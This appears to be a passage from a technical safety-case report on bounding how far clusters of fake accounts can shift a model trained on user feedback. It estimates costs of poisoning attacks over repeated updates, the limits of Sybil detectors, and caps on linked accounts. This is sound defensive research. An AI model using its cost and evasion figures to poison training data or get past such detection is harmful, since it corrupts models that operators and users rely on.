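The 0.5% figure may not hold at other dataset sizes either. Suppose the company ran its tests with 100,000 accounts, found that the model could withstand just under 500 attacking accounts, and scaled this up to 5,000 in a million. If the damage depends on the number of poisoned ratings instead of their share, as in the experiments on chat models, the limit is still 500 accounts and the attack costs $50. The company would have to repeat its tests at different dataset sizes to find out whether the number or the share matters.

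### Repeated updates

The company's tests covered a single update. If each update starts from the previous model, a smaller group of accounts can push in the same direction every time. Suppose honest feedback undoes a fraction λ of the accumulated shift between updates. With k accounts, the total shift then levels off at

$$\frac{kC}{\lambda n}$$

If λ is 0.1, the total can reach ten times the shift from one update. The next table applies this to 100 updates, assuming that behaviour becomes unacceptable at the same total shift as in the company's test.

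| What happens between updates | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.10 each | Price per account for a $1 million attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company goes back to the original model | 5,000 | $500 | $200 |
| Honest feedback undoes 10% of the shift | 500 | $50 | $2,000 |
| The whole shift remains | 50 | $5 | $20,000 |

The claim therefore has to state the period T and the number of updates in it. A company that tests one update and then makes 100 could be wrong about the safe value of k by a factor of 100, even if it knows exactly how many accounts each actor has.

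Limiting how often each account can join an update doesn't reduce an attacker's influence if the limit affects all accounts equally. If each account can join only one update in ten, the attacker's accounts contribute a tenth as often. But each update also averages about a tenth as many accounts, so each contribution counts about ten times as much. The limit helps only against accounts that would otherwise take part more often than average.

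An attacker can also reuse accounts. Selvam and colleagues estimated that attacking one note on Community Notes with ten accounts costs about $30, of which only $0.50 is for the votes. If the accounts survived and needed no further upkeep, an attacker could use them against 100 notes for $80, or $0.80 per note, though X's other safeguards can make this harder.

The safety case should also specify whether k counts the accounts an attacker holds at once or over the whole period. An attacker who runs 1,000 accounts and replaces them every month uses 12,000 in a year. For a clipped average, k is 1,000, because only the accounts taking part in each update count. If each account can submit one rating to a training set collected over the year, k is 12,000.

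### Evidence for a value of k

**The attacker's budget.** An operator can name the attackers it wants to withstand and work out how many accounts they can afford. For example, Clymer and colleagues define a novice as having less than $30,000. At $0.10 per account, $30,000 buys 300,000 accounts, 60 times the limit in the million-account example. Accounts would have to cost at least $6 each to keep such an attacker within the limit.

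This argument at least makes clear which attackers it leaves out. But it depends on a market price the operator doesn't control, and an attacker may be able to steal accounts or recruit supporters for free. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues also concede that they see almost no way to stop a well-funded attacker who hires many real people to cast votes that look legitimate.

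The largest cluster of accounts found in past investigations gives only a lower bound on how large k can be. If the company in the example has never found a cluster of more than 800 accounts, there may be no larger ones, or the larger ones may belong to attackers who hide them better.

If a detector removes 90% of an attacker's accounts before they influence the model, the attacker has to buy ten times as many, which raises the effective price per account from $0.10 to $1. To raise it to $200 through detection alone, the company could miss only one fake account in 2,000. It would also have to keep false alarms low, since even a 1% rate would remove 10,000 of a million honest accounts.

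A detection rate also depends on the attacks in the test. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) describes a test in which researchers disguised Sybils' blockchain transactions by changing their timing and order and adding ordinary-looking ones. The strongest conventional detector proved brittle because the added transactions changed the statistics it relied on. A method based on file compression can still pick up repeated patterns in the Sybils' activity. But the researchers invented the disguises instead of taking them from real attacks, so the test doesn't measure what share of real clusters either method would find.

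If the company certifies each user's identity and allows five accounts per person, an attacker needs 1,000 people to get 5,000 accounts. The safety case then assumes that nobody can recruit, deceive or steal from that many people without the company noticing. This assumption is easier to defend than one about phone numbers.

In Porcelli's token design, automated programs also count toward the quota of the person who vouches for them, so someone running 50 AI agents doesn't get 50 quotas.

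With certified identity, the safety case has to define what counts as one actor. If an actor is one person, k is five. If an actor can be a company that asks its 10,000 employees to upvote its products, k could be 50,000, even though every account belongs to a real person.

### Clusters that nobody has found

Undetected clusters are the biggest gap in the evidence for k, especially when an operator relies on past investigations or detection rates. The claim has to hold for every actor, so a single missed cluster would invalidate it. Suppose ten attackers each control more than 5,000 accounts, and the operator has a 95% chance of detecting each cluster. If the detections are independent, the operator still has about a 40% chance of missing at least one.

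Ecologists estimate how many animals they haven't seen by comparing two separate surveys, and an operator can try the same method with two detectors. Suppose one detector finds 40 clusters, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both lists. The second detector found half of the first one's clusters, which suggests that its 30 are about half of the total. That gives an estimate of 60 clusters. The two detectors together found 50, so about ten remain undiscovered.

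But this estimate assumes that escaping one detector doesn't make a cluster more likely to escape the other. A careful attacker who uses separate payment cards, network addresses and writing styles may escape both, and then the estimate will be too low. The estimate also doesn't measure the size of the missing clusters, and k depends on the largest one.

The operator might get a better test by planting clusters itself. It could give a red team a budget to buy and maintain as many accounts as possible, then see how many survive for a month. This extends the method Clymer and colleagues propose for account bans, in which experts adjust the results for illegal strategies that the red team can't use. The test would measure prices, sharing and detection together.

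Repeating the test with different cluster sizes would show at what size detection stops working. If investigators find 19 of 20 planted clusters of 5,000 accounts but only four of 20 clusters of 500, the company has some evidence against a single large attack but very little against a gradual one that uses small clusters. NIST similarly reports that methods for removing poisoned data work better when the attacker controls a large fraction of the data. Real attackers may hide better than the red team, so the results give the company a reason to raise k but don't prove an upper limit.

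### Capping linked groups of accounts

An operator that finds links between accounts can limit their combined influence without proving that one person controls them. Links might include a shared phone number, payment card, device or source of funds. For a linked group S, the server adds up the members' contributions and clips the total:

$$G_S = \sum_{i \in S} g_i, \qquad \hat G_S = G_S \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|G_S\|}\right)$$

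If an attacker's accounts fall into j groups, the largest shift in one round is jC/n instead of kC/n. For example, if accounts are grouped by payment card, an attacker with 5,000 accounts on 50 cards has the influence of 50 accounts. The safety case then needs an upper bound on j, the number of groups one actor can keep separate. An extra group should cost more than an extra account, because each group needs its own phone number, card or device.

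Some evidence suggests that even a simple link between accounts can be useful. In a study of Google accounts that Maleki and colleagues cite, 58% of abusive accounts were in clusters of five or more that shared a phone number. The other 42% were in smaller clusters, so a cap that affected only large clusters would have missed them.

Maleki and colleagues also compared capping the number of accounts per phone number with raising prices. In their example, a SIM card cost three times as much as a single verification code but could support five accounts. A cap of three accounts per number raised the attacker's cost for 60 accounts from $5.38 to $8.74, which removed the saving from using one SIM card for several accounts. An honest person with one account still paid about $0.15. Raising the price of a verification code by $0.01 affected only honest users, because the attacker was using SIM cards.

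However, a cap can count different people as one account. Families share payment cards, and students at a university may share a network address. If 2,000 students counted as one account, each would lose up to 99.95% of their influence. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations leave out the harm to honest people who keep several accounts on one number.

False merges become much worse if the operator groups accounts through chains of links, putting A and C together because both are linked to B. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If the linking method wrongly connects two pairs in every million, each account has an average of two false links. Random-graph theory predicts that about 80% of the accounts would then fall into one group. Real mistakes aren't random, so the figure would differ, but a method that rarely errs on individual pairs can still be useless for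 building groups.

An operator can reduce the damage by requiring two independent kinds of link before merging accounts, though an attacker can then escape merging by avoiding just one of them. It can also give larger groups more influence, for example by letting a group of s accounts contribute up to C√s. The 2,000 students would then have the influence of about 45 accounts, and an attacker with 5,000 linked accounts would have the influence of about 71. This limits honest groups less than a fixed cap would, but it also leaves attackers more influence.

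As with FoolsGold, attackers can also silence honest raters by imitating them or using the same network, so that the operator puts the attackers and the honest raters under one cap. Grouping accounts by links that outsiders can't easily create, such as a shared payment card, is safer than grouping them by similar ratings, which anyone can copy.

### When to reopen the argument

The evidence for k can become outdated even if the learning system doesn't change. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends linking each safety claim to the assumptions behind its evidence, then recording whether those assumptions still hold while the system is running. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, similarly requires developers to track measurements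 that could reveal a violated safety claim.

For a bounded-influence argument, these measurements should cover accounts as well as the model. The table gives examples for the million-account company, assuming it has raised the account price to $200.

| Observation | Step affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts become cheaper | 3 | The price falls to $120, so 5,000 accounts cost $600,000 |
| Investigators find an unexpectedly large cluster | 3 | Only one of three detectors noticed a cluster of 2,000 accounts |
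| Honest users leave | 4 | Active accounts fall to 400,000, so k must stay below 2,000 |
| Updates become more frequent | 2 | There are twice as many updates in period T, so the safe value of k may halve |
| The developer changes the model or training method | 5 | The new model may react more strongly to the same contributions |

The price of an account can change quickly. In the study of Google accounts that Maleki and colleagues cite, prices across the market fell by 30–40% while sellers heavily used free internet phone numbers. Prices recovered after Google penalised registrations from the providers that sellers abused most.

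The operator's own decisions can have a similar effect. In 2023, the anonymity network Tor raised the number of relays (volunteer servers that carry its traffic) allowed at one network address from two to eight. By Maleki and colleagues' model, this made it 8% to 72% cheaper for an attacker to control a quarter of the servers that help users find hidden websites, depending on how much an address costs compared with a relay. A company that lets more accounts share a phone number should therefore revisit k, even if the change is only meant to help families.

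A changed model needs what *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls assurance renewal, a check on whether an earlier safety claim still applies to the new version. The paper recommends measuring an update in a limited trial before giving it full authority. ETSI similarly recommends treating a major update as a new version that needs new security tests. Repeating every test after each update would be impractical for a model that learns continuously, but the operator could set a limit on total change and repeat the trial attacks whenever the model reaches it.

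The operator also has to respond fast enough. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer has a month to correct a growing risk, because the simulated risk took three months to reach the danger threshold after safeguards failed. They say the month is arbitrary and faster threats need a faster response. At its fastest pace of one release every five hours, Cursor would make 144 releases in 30 days. An attacker with a few accounts could do a lot in that time, so a system that releases updates this often may need to stop learning automatically when an indicator crosses its limit.

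After stopping, the operator needs a safe version to return to. ETSI recommends being able to restore a known good state, but if a cluster has been active for months, the last good version may be very old. The operator could instead retrain without the cluster's contributions if it recorded which account supplied them. A company that permanently separates feedback from accounts to protect privacy can't do this, and would have to choose between the old model and one the attacker has influenced.
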